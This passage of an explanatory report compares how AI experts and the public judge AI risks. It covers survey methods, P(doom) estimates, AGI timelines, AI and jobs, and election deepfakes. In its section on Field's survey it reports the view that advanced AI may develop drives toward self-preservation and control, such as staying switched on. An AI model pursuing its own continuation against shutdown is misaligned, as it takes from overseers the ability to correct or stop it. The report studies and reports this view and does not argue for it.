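The UCL team sought AI researchers regardless of their views on AI's dangers. It emailed 99,516 people who had posted papers in four AI categories of the online repository arXiv between January 2020 and February 2024. Some respondents do highly theoretical work and others apply AI in other sciences, and none needed to have studied AI's harms to take part.

The Delphi team required participants to have two years in a relevant job or three substantive contributions to research on AI risk and governance. The team invited people from its own database, asked them to nominate colleagues, contacted professional networks, and published a form that anyone could use to volunteer. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than other experts, and most worried about their own specialism.

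Self-selection can change an answer greatly. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey at Harvard University that adapted a question about extinction from an earlier survey of AI researchers. The Harvard respondents had chosen to attend an event on the subject, and their median answer was in the 40–60 percent range. The AI researchers' median was 5 percent, but their mean was 16.2 percent because a minority gave very high answers. The difference between means and medians also matters for the Delphi figures, since Saeri and colleagues report means and the Forecasting Research Institute reports medians.

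Experts' professional interests probably affect how they rank harms as well as how concerned they are. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Most Think Governance Is Failing*, the top concerns included labour market disruption, democratic backsliding, and regulatory capture, in which AI companies gain power over the governments meant to oversee them.

People who study a hazard may worry about it because they know more, and people who build a technology may be relaxed because they like it or earn their living from it. The disagreement between risk specialists and AI researchers therefore does not show that the specialists are biased and the researchers neutral. O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers in companies were more likely than those elsewhere to say that the public worries too much about AI's risks.

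### Controllable tools and uncontrollable agents

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people to find out whether knowledge explains the disagreement. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) Most respondents were academic machine-learning researchers, with a smaller number from industry and about ten AI safety researchers. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements and their familiarity with several technical terms.

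The answers formed two clusters. In the first, AI is a controllable tool, future systems will have no goals of their own, people can switch them off if they misbehave, and talk of catastrophe is overstated. In the second, AI is an uncontrollable agent, advanced systems will develop drives towards self-preservation and control, and technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Experts who held the first view tended to want advanced AI sooner. The clusters group statements rather than experts, so many experts may hold views between the two.

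Most respondents knew little about safety research. Sixty-three percent had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Fifty-eight percent had at most heard of "scalable oversight", which means methods of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. Respondents who knew "scalable oversight" well were less likely than the rest to agree that we can always just turn AI off (15 percent compared with 41 percent).

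Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. The evidence is modest. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, so each accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in the other. It is also unclear which causes which, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. Much of the correlation may also come from the few safety researchers, who know the terms and worry about the risks.

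An experiment in the same survey could have helped settle this. Each participant read one of four short texts and then rated the nine statements again. The texts were an account of the alignment problem by Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher; Bill Joy's older warning about several technologies; a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner; and, for comparison, a *Wired* article that did not mention existential risk. Opinion moved slightly towards concern, but no text had a statistically significant effect.

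Field takes this as a sign that the two worldviews are robust, but the experiment may well have been too small to detect a moderate effect. Only 87 people reached the final part of the survey, or about 22 for each text. A five-minute excerpt is also a poor substitute for the years of reading that separate a safety researcher from a computer-vision engineer. The experiment is some evidence that one good article won't bring experts together, but it provides little evidence about whether deeper study would.

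The survey shows how recruitment affects results. On a scale where 5 means strong agreement, safety researchers averaged 1.57 on the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated, while academics averaged 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. Changing the mix of respondents would therefore change the average even if nobody changed their mind. Wording also matters. Seventy-seven percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 percent agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. The two statements are compatible, but a headline based on either one alone would misrepresent people who agreed with both.

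### The dispute over the AI Impacts survey

Much of the earlier debate about expert opinion relied on one survey, whose answers are now three years old. In October 2023, AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports that the median respondent put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment at 5 or 10 percent, depending on how the question was worded.

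O'Donovan and colleagues object that the survey treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future. In their view, asking for the probability of a catastrophe hides how varied and uncertain researchers' opinions are and excludes other ways of thinking about risk. They also point out that the organisation behind the survey focuses on existential risk.

Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, had answered several such criticisms in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, written after the UCL team released its first results in 2025. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, so people who fear extinction had no special reason to take part. Respondents were paid, and about 95 percent of those who started the survey finished it. Those who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5 percent.

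Grace in turn criticises the UCL survey for a response rate of 4 percent, against 15 percent for AI Impacts. The UCL team reports a rate of 7.6 percent, which counts everyone who started the survey. The 4,260 people whose answers the team analysed are 4.3 percent of those invited. The AI Impacts rate is about twice even the higher UCL figure, but in both surveys the great majority of people invited never replied.

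The reply deals well with the charge that worried people swamped the sample. It does less to show that the probabilities mean much. If somebody who can barely remember thinking about a question gives the same answer as everyone else, 5 percent may simply be what people write when they think something unlikely but cannot rule it out. Grace doubts this, arguing that people who meant one in a million would have written 0 or 1. But the form of the question clearly affected the answers. The median was 5 percent for extinction or disempowerment from AI advances in general, and 10 percent when the question specified human inability to control AI, which is only one of the ways it could happen. (The answers were closer than the medians suggest, with 47 and 51 percent of respondents giving at least 10 percent.)

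Questions about timing produced a far larger inconsistency. Respondents gave a 50 percent chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When asked about every occupation instead of every task, they gave the same odds by 2116, although an occupation is little more than a collection of tasks.

Grace claims only that such forecasts refute the idea that nobody who works in AI takes extinction seriously, not that the forecasts are reliable. The survey supports that claim, and it also produced a ranking much like the UCL one. When Grace and colleagues asked how much concern 11 scenarios deserved over the next thirty years, 86 percent chose "substantial" or "extreme" for the spread of false information, the highest share for any scenario. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with badly set goals ranked below several more familiar harms, including manipulation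 of public opinion and economic inequality. The two teams get similar answers when they ask similar questions, so they disagree mainly about which question is worth asking.

### When the experts answered, and what they expected

AI Impacts ran another wave of its survey in 2024, but in October 2025 it still described the results as coming soon, and its newest published answers were two years old. Opinion may have changed since then. In 2023, 35 percent of its respondents said that slower AI progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half of the researchers in a newer survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. The questions are too different to measure a trend, but the results are a reason not to present answers from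 2023 or 2024 as current expert opinion.

The year matters partly because fears about advanced AI depend on when people expect it to arrive. In the UCL survey, 5 percent of those who thought artificial general intelligence (AGI) inevitable named existential risk or alignment as their greatest worry, compared with 1 percent of those who did not. Those who did not think AGI inevitable were much more likely to name hype (10 percent, compared with 2 percent).

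*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in June 2026, defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If this happens, the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The experts' median answers therefore imply a 40 percent chance of AGI by 2050, half of the 80 percent, so a newspaper reporting that "experts expect AGI by 2050" would overstate their forecast.

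The middle half of the expert's range ran from 2039 to 2065. Someone with these expectations could reasonably leave a takeover by superhuman AI off a list of worries for the next five years and still take it seriously over a lifetime.

These dates may well be too late. The median expert on the panel predicted that the top score on a difficult programming benchmark would be 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent on one set of the benchmark's problems soon after the survey closed. Misjudging a benchmark does not prove that the same people misjudge AGI, let alone catastrophe. But if experts expect capabilities to arrive later than they do, they will probably also rank the harms that depend on those capabilities too low.

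### Which ranking suits which question

Experts can appear to see more or less risk in AI than the public does, depending on the survey. In the German study, experts saw less risk than the public. On the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, experts gave the major harm event by 2050 a 62 percent chance, while the public gave it 35 percent. Yet in the panel's previous survey, the experts were also more optimistic: 57.5 percent expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 42 percent of the public. These results are compatible, because people can expect a technology to cause a serious accident and still think it worthwhile.

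O'Donovan and colleagues found a third pattern, in which the researchers they surveyed and the British public chose the same three leading harms from a list (disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime) but differed much more about benefits. Over a third of the public, but fewer than 1 percent of the researchers, thought AI could have no positive impact on people's lives. This fits the German finding that ratings of benefit account for most of the gap in overall verdicts, although the UCL study compared researchers from 92 countries with only the British public.

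The UCL survey is the best of these sources for a journalist who wants to know what AI researchers typically worry about, provided the article gives the survey's date. It cannot show how likely those harms are. A government deciding which harms to prepare for over five years would learn more from the Delphi study, which covers many risks on one scale and includes specialists in them. The government should treat the results as broad groups of more and less severe risks, because the differences among the top risks are tiny. It would also need evidence on which risks it can reduce and at what cost, which the Delphi study did not ask about.

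An insurer or safety agency that needs the probability of a specific event should prefer the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. Its questions define the event and set a deadline, so some forecasts can later be checked, and its superforecasters have a track record in other fields. Superforecasters and specialists sometimes disagree. In the earlier Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38 percent, while AI experts put it at 3 percent. Neither group has a track record of predicting extinctions, so no survey can yet show which of these estimates is better.

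## Job loss: a harm the public fears more than experts do

The public and AI experts disagree about the risk of job loss, even though governments measure unemployment every month. The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 US adults in August 2024 and put many of the same questions to 1,013 AI experts between August and October. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports that 56 percent of the public were extremely or very concerned about AI eliminating jobs, compared with 25 percent of the experts. But the experts worried as much as the public did about inaccurate information and bias.

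| | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Highly concerned about job loss | 56% | 25% |
| Highly concerned about inaccurate information | 66% | 70% |
| Highly concerned about bias | 55% | 55% |
| Expect fewer jobs overall within 20 years | 64% | 39% |
| Expect fewer jobs for cashiers | 73% | 73% |
| Expect fewer jobs for truck drivers | 33% | 62% |
| Expect fewer jobs for lawyers | 23% | 38% |
| Expect fewer jobs for teachers | 43% | 31% |
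| Think AI will benefit them personally | 24% | 76% |
| Have little or no confidence in companies to use AI responsibly | 59% | 55% |

Pew surveyed experts from a list of authors and presenters at 21 conferences in 2023 and 2024. These ranged from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, to meetings on ethics, government and finance. Of the 8,377 people listed, 12 percent completed the survey. Two-thirds of the respondents worked at universities, 21 percent worked at companies, and 40 percent were students. Pew did not weight their answers, so the figures describe only the people who replied. Most of them also know more about AI than about labour markets. A researcher may be able to judge whether software will be capable of drafting a contract, but the number of lawyers that firms then employ depends partly on how much more legal work clients buy once it is cheaper.

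The two groups disagree about what will happen and how much it matters. Thirty-nine percent of the experts expected fewer jobs but only 25 percent were highly concerned, so more than a third of those who expected job losses were not highly concerned about them. The experts were more pessimistic than the public about some occupations, including lawyers, and were almost twice as likely to expect fewer jobs for truck drivers.

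The public has become more pessimistic since then. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 79 percent of Americans expect AI to reduce the number of US jobs over the next ten years, up from 73 percent in 2025. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in March that 70 percent expected AI to reduce job opportunities, up from 56 percent a year earlier. Neither poll included experts, so we can't tell from them whether the gap has widened.

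The polls differ on whether young people are more pessimistic than average. In Quinnipiac's poll, Generation Z was the most pessimistic age group, at 81 percent. In Gallup's, the figure for people aged 18 to 29 rose from 62 to 75 percent in a year but was still slightly below the average. The wording may explain the difference. Gallup asked about the number of jobs in the country, while Quinnipiac asked about "job opportunities", which may make job seekers think of their own search.

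### Why the public worries more

Polls give only limited support to the idea that the public fears job losses from AI because people fear for their own jobs. Among employed people in Quinnipiac's poll, 71 percent of white-collar and 73 percent of blue-collar workers expected fewer opportunities, but only 30 percent were concerned that AI might make their own job obsolete, up from 21 percent in 2025. Balara (2026), in *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*, reports a similar contrast from a Fox News poll. Voters thought by 56 to 21 percent that AI hurts job creation in the United States, but only by 30 to 26 percent that it hurts their own lives. These beliefs are compatible, since AI could destroy millions of jobs and still spare most workers. They also fit the optimism bias that Carbone and colleagues measured among Italian workers.

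The experts' own jobs are exposed to AI too, but exposure doesn't always lead to worry. About half or more of the experts expected AI to reduce the number of software engineers, and one told Pew's interviewers they were excited about automating code even though this competed with their own job.

Familiarity may help explain why people think job loss is likely, but it is a weaker explanation for why they fear it. People have seen machines replace workers for generations, and anyone who has used a self-checkout can picture a shop with fewer cashiers. The public and the experts gave identical answers about cashiers. They differed most on truck drivers, whom few Americans have seen a machine replace. But a driverless truck is easy to imagine, so ease of imagining can't fully explain the difference. Americans may have doubted the technology, as only 19 percent thought that the AI of 2024 would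 drive people around better than a human driver, compared with 51 percent of the experts. The classic account of unknown risk also holds that familiarity should make a hazard less worrying, yet more than half the public were highly concerned about job loss.

Lack of control is part of dread, and workers usually have little say in whether an employer buys software to replace them. However, 55 percent of the public and 57 percent of the experts wanted more control over how AI is used in their lives, so the two groups barely differ in their general wish for control. The question was not specifically about work, so the public may still feel more helpless than experts do about losing a job.

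Distrust of employers does not explain the gap either, at least as Pew measured it. The experts were hardly more confident than the public that companies would use AI responsibly, and 60 percent of those at universities had little or no confidence. Gallup's trend supports this. Americans' trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell to 27 percent in 2026 but was still somewhat higher than in 2023 and 2024, when fewer people expected job losses. A person could trust a company not to misuse their data and still expect it to cut staff whenever that saves money.

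Company salaries probably don't explain why experts worry less than the public about job loss, because academics' views of AI are much closer to those of experts in industry than to the public's. In Pew's data, 55 percent of experts at universities and 63 percent of those at companies expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, compared with 17 percent of the public. But academics also have a stake in AI, which has made their skills valuable and their field important, and Pew's data don't show whether their optimism comes from that stake or from honest enthusiasm.

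Experts and the public differ most over who gains from AI. Three-quarters of the experts expected to benefit personally, compared with a quarter of the public. Seventy-three percent of the experts thought AI would improve how people do their jobs, against 23 percent of the public. The German ratings of job loss show a similar pattern, with the groups differing over benefit but hardly at all over risk. Someone who expects to gain from automation has less reason to worry about it, even if they expect as many job losses as someone who doesn't. But the evidence is only a correlation, and people who generally like AI could be both more likely to expect benefits and less likely to worry.

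### Social position and perceived risk

Research on older hazards suggests that how dangerous a technology looks to people depends partly on how much they gain from it and how much power they have over it. In *Gender, Race, and Perception of Environmental Health Risks*, Flynn, Slovic and Mertz (1994) analysed telephone interviews with 1,512 Americans, who rated the health risks of 25 hazards, including nuclear power, cigarettes and radon. White men gave lower ratings than white women for all 25. Nonwhite men and women differed reliably only on stress. This counts against a biological explanation, since a biological difference between men and women should appear in every race.

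A minority of white men produced most of the effect. Flynn and colleagues compared the 246 who gave the lowest risk ratings with everyone else. These men were more likely to have a degree (43 percent compared with 26 percent), had higher incomes, and were more likely to trust government and industry to manage technological risks (48 percent compared with 31 percent). The researchers suggested that white men may feel safer than other people because they run so much of the world and gain so much from it.

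They acknowledged that their data could not fully test this. After they adjusted for income, education, politics and perceived control over health risks, race and gender still predicted risk ratings almost as strongly. If social advantage is the cause, it must work through something these measures missed. *Gender, Race, and Risk Perception*, a later paper, considers cultural outlook as a rival explanation, since the sceptical men also tended to hold anti-egalitarian and individualist views.

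Based on this research, one would expect Pew's experts to see little risk, since 74 percent were men, 86 percent had postgraduate training, and most expected to benefit from AI. Only 36 percent of the female experts thought AI would be good for the country, compared with 63 percent of the men, and the women worried more about bias, data misuse and inaccurate information. But women and men were about equally concerned about job loss, so a sample with more women would have left the experts' 25 percent roughly unchanged. Even on AI's effect on the country, equal numbers of men and women would have lowered the experts' optimism only from 56 to about 50 percent, still about three times the public's.

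Race complicates the comparison further, because half of the experts were Asian and only 32 percent were white. Among the general public, English-speaking Asian adults were more optimistic than average, with 31 percent expecting AI to be good for the country. The make-up of the expert sample may explain some of the gap, but not most of it.

Quinnipiac's poll shows a clearer pattern by income. In households earning over $200,000, 52 percent were very or somewhat excited about AI, compared with 29 percent in those earning under $50,000. Concern barely differed, at 76 and 79 percent. A better position in society may therefore raise people's hopes for AI more than it reduces their sense of its risks.

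### What the employment data show

Payroll records provide the best-known evidence that AI is already affecting employment. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used data from ADP, which processes wages for American employers. They ranked occupations by how far AI could do their tasks, then tracked employment after the release of ChatGPT. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed occupations fell by 16 percent relative to less exposed ones, after they adjusted for changes that affected whole firms. Employment of experienced workers stayed stable.

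In their 2026 revision of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, the researchers gave prominence to a simpler measure. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. For every 100 young people who had worked in the exposed occupations, about 89 remained, whereas keeping pace would have meant 110. That is a shortfall of 19 percent. The same measure gave 15 percent a year earlier, so the gap has widened. (The 16 percent comes from a different method and doesn't belong in that series.)

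Most of the shortfall came from firms hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing them. It was concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help with them. However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no sign of widespread job loss. Across all ages, employment in the sample rose by about 6 percent overall and by about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

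Whether AI caused the young workers' shortfall is still in dispute. The gap persists when the researchers leave out technology firms, and it kept widening long after interest rates peaked, which weakens two common alternative explanations. But it shrinks when they account for education, and exposed and unexposed occupations had already begun to diverge in some ways before ChatGPT. The gap is also larger in the ADP data, which over-represent big firms, than in national surveys. Estimates that adjust for changes within firms, as the 16 percent figure does, changed more than the simple comparison when the team improved its data processing. The researchers describe their results as early indicators, not as estimates of what AI has caused.

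Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for the same effect in the government's monthly household survey and did not find it. They studied graduates aged 22 to 25 in June, July and August 2026, the months when a new class looks for work and unemployment among young graduates usually peaks. Unemployment was no higher than expected for the season, and it had not risen significantly compared with older graduates or young people without degrees. Official figures leave out people who want a job but have not searched in the past four weeks, so Fairlie and Wu added them. Including them raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but there was still no significant increase in 2026.

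These results conflict less than they seem to. A graduate who can't find a programming job and works in a restaurant instead isn't counted in an exposed occupation in the payroll data, but isn't unemployed either. The household survey is also much smaller, so it could miss a moderate effect. Fairlie and Wu cite four recent studies that find sizeable declines in exposed occupations and four that find limited effects or other causes. They also note that AI executives disagree. Dario Amodei of Anthropic warned in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs, while Sam Altman of OpenAI has said that AI has displaced fewer workers than expected.

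The newest official figures do not settle the question. Rainey (2026) reports in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that American employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000. Unemployment still fell to 4.0 percent, because about 178,000 people left the workforce. An economist Rainey quotes called the jobs report "awesomely strong", arguing that nearly everyone who wants a job has one. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) linked the slowdown to high interest rates and inflation, not to AI.

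Employers' own explanations link job losses to AI more directly. In *Challenger Report*, Blumenfeld (2026) counted 75,321 job cuts announced by US employers in November, 71 percent more than in October. Companies attributed about 21,000 of these cuts (28 percent) to AI, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). Yet announced cuts for the first 11 months of the year were 41 percent lower than in the same period of 2025. A company's stated reason is also weak evidence, since investors may prefer news of automation to news of falling sales. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen has called AI a scapegoat for cuts that firms wanted to make anyway, though as a technology investor he has an interest in saying so.

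The evidence is against the claim that AI has already reduced total employment in the United States, though there is decent support for the claim that it has made some occupations harder for young people to enter. The public may still be right about future job losses, even if many people are wrong about the losses so far. Pew asked about the next twenty years and Gallup about the next ten, and current employment data can't show whose forecast is right. Small effects so far offer little reassurance if AI becomes able to do far more of people's work, as the Anthropic staff surveyed by Sacher and colleagues expect.

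People's own experience does not help them much in judging whether AI is taking jobs, either. NPR's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) describes an engineering graduate who had sent about 450 applications in a year and had about 19 interviews but no offers. Applicants don't see why they were rejected, so they can't distinguish between a hiring freeze, high interest rates and a chatbot that does a junior analyst's work, and AI is probably the easiest of the three to picture. Because people have lost jobs to machines before, they can accept that AI is taking jobs now without much proof. They would probably want stronger evidence before believing in a harm they knew only from films.

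## Election deepfakes: a harm both groups call realistic

The public and experts disagree about job loss, but both worry about AI spreading false information. Pew found almost no gap between them on this, and the researchers in the AI Impacts survey ranked it above every other scenario. The standard example is the election deepfake. A deepfake is an image, recording or video that AI has generated or altered so that a real person appears to say or do something they never did. The word comes from a Reddit user who began posting pornographic videos in 2017 with actresses' faces pasted onto other women's bodies. Some researchers now use it for any AI-generated image.

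In January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a phone call in which a clone of President Joe Biden's voice urged them not to vote. A New Orleans street magician had made the recording for a political consultant. The magician said it took 20 minutes and cost $1, according to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*.

That same month the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation and disinformation as the world's most severe short-term risk. *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, from the Knight First Amendment Institute, quotes the Forum's warning that AI was amplifying distorted information "that could destabilize societies". For the ranking, about 1,500 people in business, government, universities and civil society rated how severe each risk would be over the next two years. Few of them study voters, and the category covered all false information,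 whether or not AI was involved. The ranking is good evidence of what worried a well-connected group at the start of an election year, but it is not a forecast that deepfakes would change results.

### Why the harm feels real

Anyone can picture a voter answering the Biden call, hearing a familiar voice and staying at home. Political lies and doctored pictures are also old problems. A 1912 American bill would have made it a crime to edit photographs of people without their consent. Many Americans had worried about online falsehoods since the Russian interference in the 2016 election, so they could see deepfakes as making an existing problem worse.

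The robocall also had a culprit, the consultant Steve Kramer. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telephone services and had enforced rules against such calls for years, fined him $6 million, though a New Hampshire jury acquitted him of criminal charges in June 2025. People can accept all of this without believing anything new about machines, but to fear loss of control they must believe that software could act against its makers.

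Another reason is that people tend to think others are easier to fool than they are. Sacha Altay and Alberto Acerbi found in 2023 that this belief was the strongest predictor of how dangerous British and American respondents thought misinformation was. It can make people worry about deepfakes even if they have never fallen for one, and experts probably have it too.

### What researchers counted

The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, first studied 112 national elections held or scheduled since January 2023 and found AI-enabled interference in at least 19, according to King's College London's *AI-enabled influence operations* (2024). The count was a minimum because some of the elections had not yet taken place. Its second study, of the British, French and European Parliament elections in summer 2024, confirmed only 16 viral cases of AI disinformation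 or deepfakes in the British campaign and concluded that AI had no meaningful effect on any of the results, as IET's *Researchers find no evidence that AI-generated content impacted recent European elections* (2024) reports. The US presidential campaign had far more viral AI disinformation, though still a moderate amount, according to a summary of the final report in Gilbert + Tobin's *How much did AI disrupt the year of elections*.

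In evidence to the British Parliament, the Alan Turing Institute gave two main reasons for the small effect: AI produced little misleading content compared with the false statements of politicians and influencers, and the people who consumed deepfakes often agreed with them already. Both reasons are plausible, but the Institute inferred them from how much material circulated and who saw it. The first study also checked for candidates who lost when they were expected to win. Polls are often off by two or three points, so this check could detect a deepfake that swayed a tenth of the electorate but not one that swayed half a percent.

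*We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, examined every case that the magazine *WIRED* had collected from elections around the world in 2024. In 39 of the 78, nobody was trying to deceive. One Californian candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis, for example, openly used a cloned voice to talk to voters. Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that a similar fake made without AI would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars in each of the other 39 cases. The News Literacy Project, which documented false claims about the US election, found "cheap fakes" made without AI seven times as often as AI-generated content. In India, somebody made a cheap fake by cutting the word "not" from a video of the opposition leader Rahul Gandhi, so that he appeared to predict his opponent's victory.

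The sample leaves out any deepfakes that nobody exposed, because journalists had no way to collect them. The cost argument is also weaker than it looks, since ten thousand fakes at a few hundred dollars each would cost millions, and the magician needed only $1 to make his. Kapoor and Narayanan answer that getting people to look at falsehoods has always been harder than making them. The people most willing to believe a false political story are mostly partisans who already agreed with its message.

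Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier made a similar case in 2023, in *Misinformation reloaded?*, before most of these elections took place. They considered fears that generative AI would make misinformation more plentiful, more convincing and better tailored to each reader. They argued that falsehoods were already abundant and that a small minority of people consumed most of them, so a larger supply would reach few new readers. People could already make convincing fakes with older tools. They also saw little evidence that personalised political messages persuade much better than general ones.

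People who think limited demand for falsehoods holds deepfakes back were roughly right about how the 2024 elections would go. That supports their view, but the cause may have been different. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) suggests that influencers, political consultants and other creators made their use of AI obvious or promotional to limit the legal and reputational risks. If demand is the limit, better tools should change little, but if campaigns hold back because they fear embarrassment or a lawsuit, deepfakes should spread once campaigns see others use them without penalty.

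*Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* (Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues, 2025) measured what people saw, which is closer to measuring an effect than listing cases is. The study ran an AI detector over the images in 187,778 posts on X, Bluesky and Reddit from the week of the federal vote, and the detector flagged 5.9 percent of the images. In tests, it had caught 77.9 percent of fakes and wrongly flagged 0.8 percent of real images, so the true share was probably nearer 6.6 percent. About half of the flagged images were harmless or unrelated to politics. Politically harmful deepfakes drew only 0.1 percent of all views on X, although realistic fabricated scenes drew more views than most other political deepfakes. The study covered only still images, so it would have missed fake audio like the Biden call.

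### What the counts could miss

These figures do not measure trust. Walker (2026) reports in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* that experts fear voters will start to doubt real footage as well as believe fakes. A politician could then dismiss an embarrassing recording as AI-generated, a tactic known as the liar's dividend. Kapoor and Narayanan accept this as a real danger.

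Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested the tactic in experiments with more than 15,000 Americans. Politicians who dismissed a true scandal as misinformation gained support when people had read about the scandal, but not when they had watched it on video. The experiments predate today's video generators, and the result for video may not hold once people expect any clip to be fake. A slow loss of trust would also be hard to attribute to deepfakes, because trust in news and elections has declined for many other reasons. Election officials still take the danger seriously. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) describes survey results in which damage to public trust was one of the officials' two main concerns about AI-generated content, along with its accuracy.

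Most research also concerns national elections, though local ones may be more vulnerable. A few hundred votes can decide a mayoral race, and there may be no local newspaper to expose a fake. Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026), in *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, cite earlier evidence that local candidates and consultants may be more likely than national campaigns to use generative AI. They also mention a Louisiana mayoral candidate who partly blamed a deepfake ad for losing. A losing candidate's explanation is weak evidence, but a list of viral national fakes would probably leave out cases like this.

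The tools have also improved since 2024. In *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, Ahmed (2026) reports on tests of popular chatbots that the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, ran between February and August 2026. The chatbots consistently pushed back against election conspiracy theories, but most could not recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made it themselves. Ahmed also describes an Iranian operation that OpenAI stopped and then disclosed in October. The operatives had used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized news outlets, some of which published them. This bears on Kapoor and Narayanan's claim that distribution is the hard part, because the outlets' own readers became the audience. These fakes were written articles, though, which attract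 less attention than a deepfake of a president.

### The 2026 midterms

AI-generated advertising became common in the campaign for the November 2026 midterm elections. By May, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks American political advertising, had found 33 ads made or enhanced with AI, with about $20 million spent on them. By early September it had found 164, with just under $80 million spent, according to its report *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) gives a later total of $187 million, more than 3,000 times the amount for the 2024 cycle, which must therefore have been about $62,000 or less. Closer tracking may explain some of the increase, but surely not most of it.

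Many of the ads were jokes that nobody could mistake for real footage. *Campaigns spent millions on AI in election advertising* (Amos, 2026) describes ads that showed Steve Hilton as a gladiator in his unsuccessful campaign for governor of California and Spencer Pratt, a candidate for mayor of Los Angeles, as Batman. Others were lifelike. One video showed James Talarico, a Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, with social media posts he had written years earlier. The Express Tribune (2026) reports that the words "AI-generated" appeared in small type in a corner. An AI version of a candidate can mislead even when the words are the candidate's own, because the AI invents the tone and expression.

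This growth fits the explanation in *Generative Propaganda* better than the idea that improved tools would change little, at least for the number of deepfakes. Campaigns that avoided AI ads in 2024 apparently came to see them as acceptable. Fear of embarrassment remains, though. Some campaign operatives warned that voters might punish a candidate who tried to mislead them, according to Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026). Republicans also told Axios that AI ads were cheaper and easier to make, which is reason enough to use them even if they persuade no better than ordinary ones.

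No one yet knows whether the ads changed any votes. In late October, Dale Leal (2026) wrote in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* that their electoral and social impact was yet to be seen, and the totals published since the vote concern money. The evidence from 2024 makes a large effect on that year's national elections unlikely, but it is much less informative about small effects, local races or the 2026 ads.

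Agreement between experts and the public cannot fill that gap. Both groups heard about the same robocall, often from the same news reports, so their opinions are not independent evidence. AI researchers know how easily a model can clone a voice, but they have no special knowledge of why people vote as they do. Their agreement with the public would be stronger evidence if they had based it on data about voters.

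### State laws and the California rulings

State legislatures acted before anyone had measured an effect of deepfakes on elections. According to Gueorguieva and colleagues, 26 states passed laws between 2019 and 2025 that prohibit deceptive AI content in elections or require a label on it, and 24 of them required labels. Congress has passed no equivalent, although Representative Shontel Brown proposed a federal labelling rule in October 2026.

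A typical state law covers "materially deceptive" media, such as a realistic video of a candidate saying something they never said, and applies only in the 30 to 120 days before an election. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* explains that many of these laws also require the maker to have intended to harm a candidate, which is difficult to prove. Under California's rules, Pratt would have to label a video only if it was meant to harm a candidate or deceive voters.

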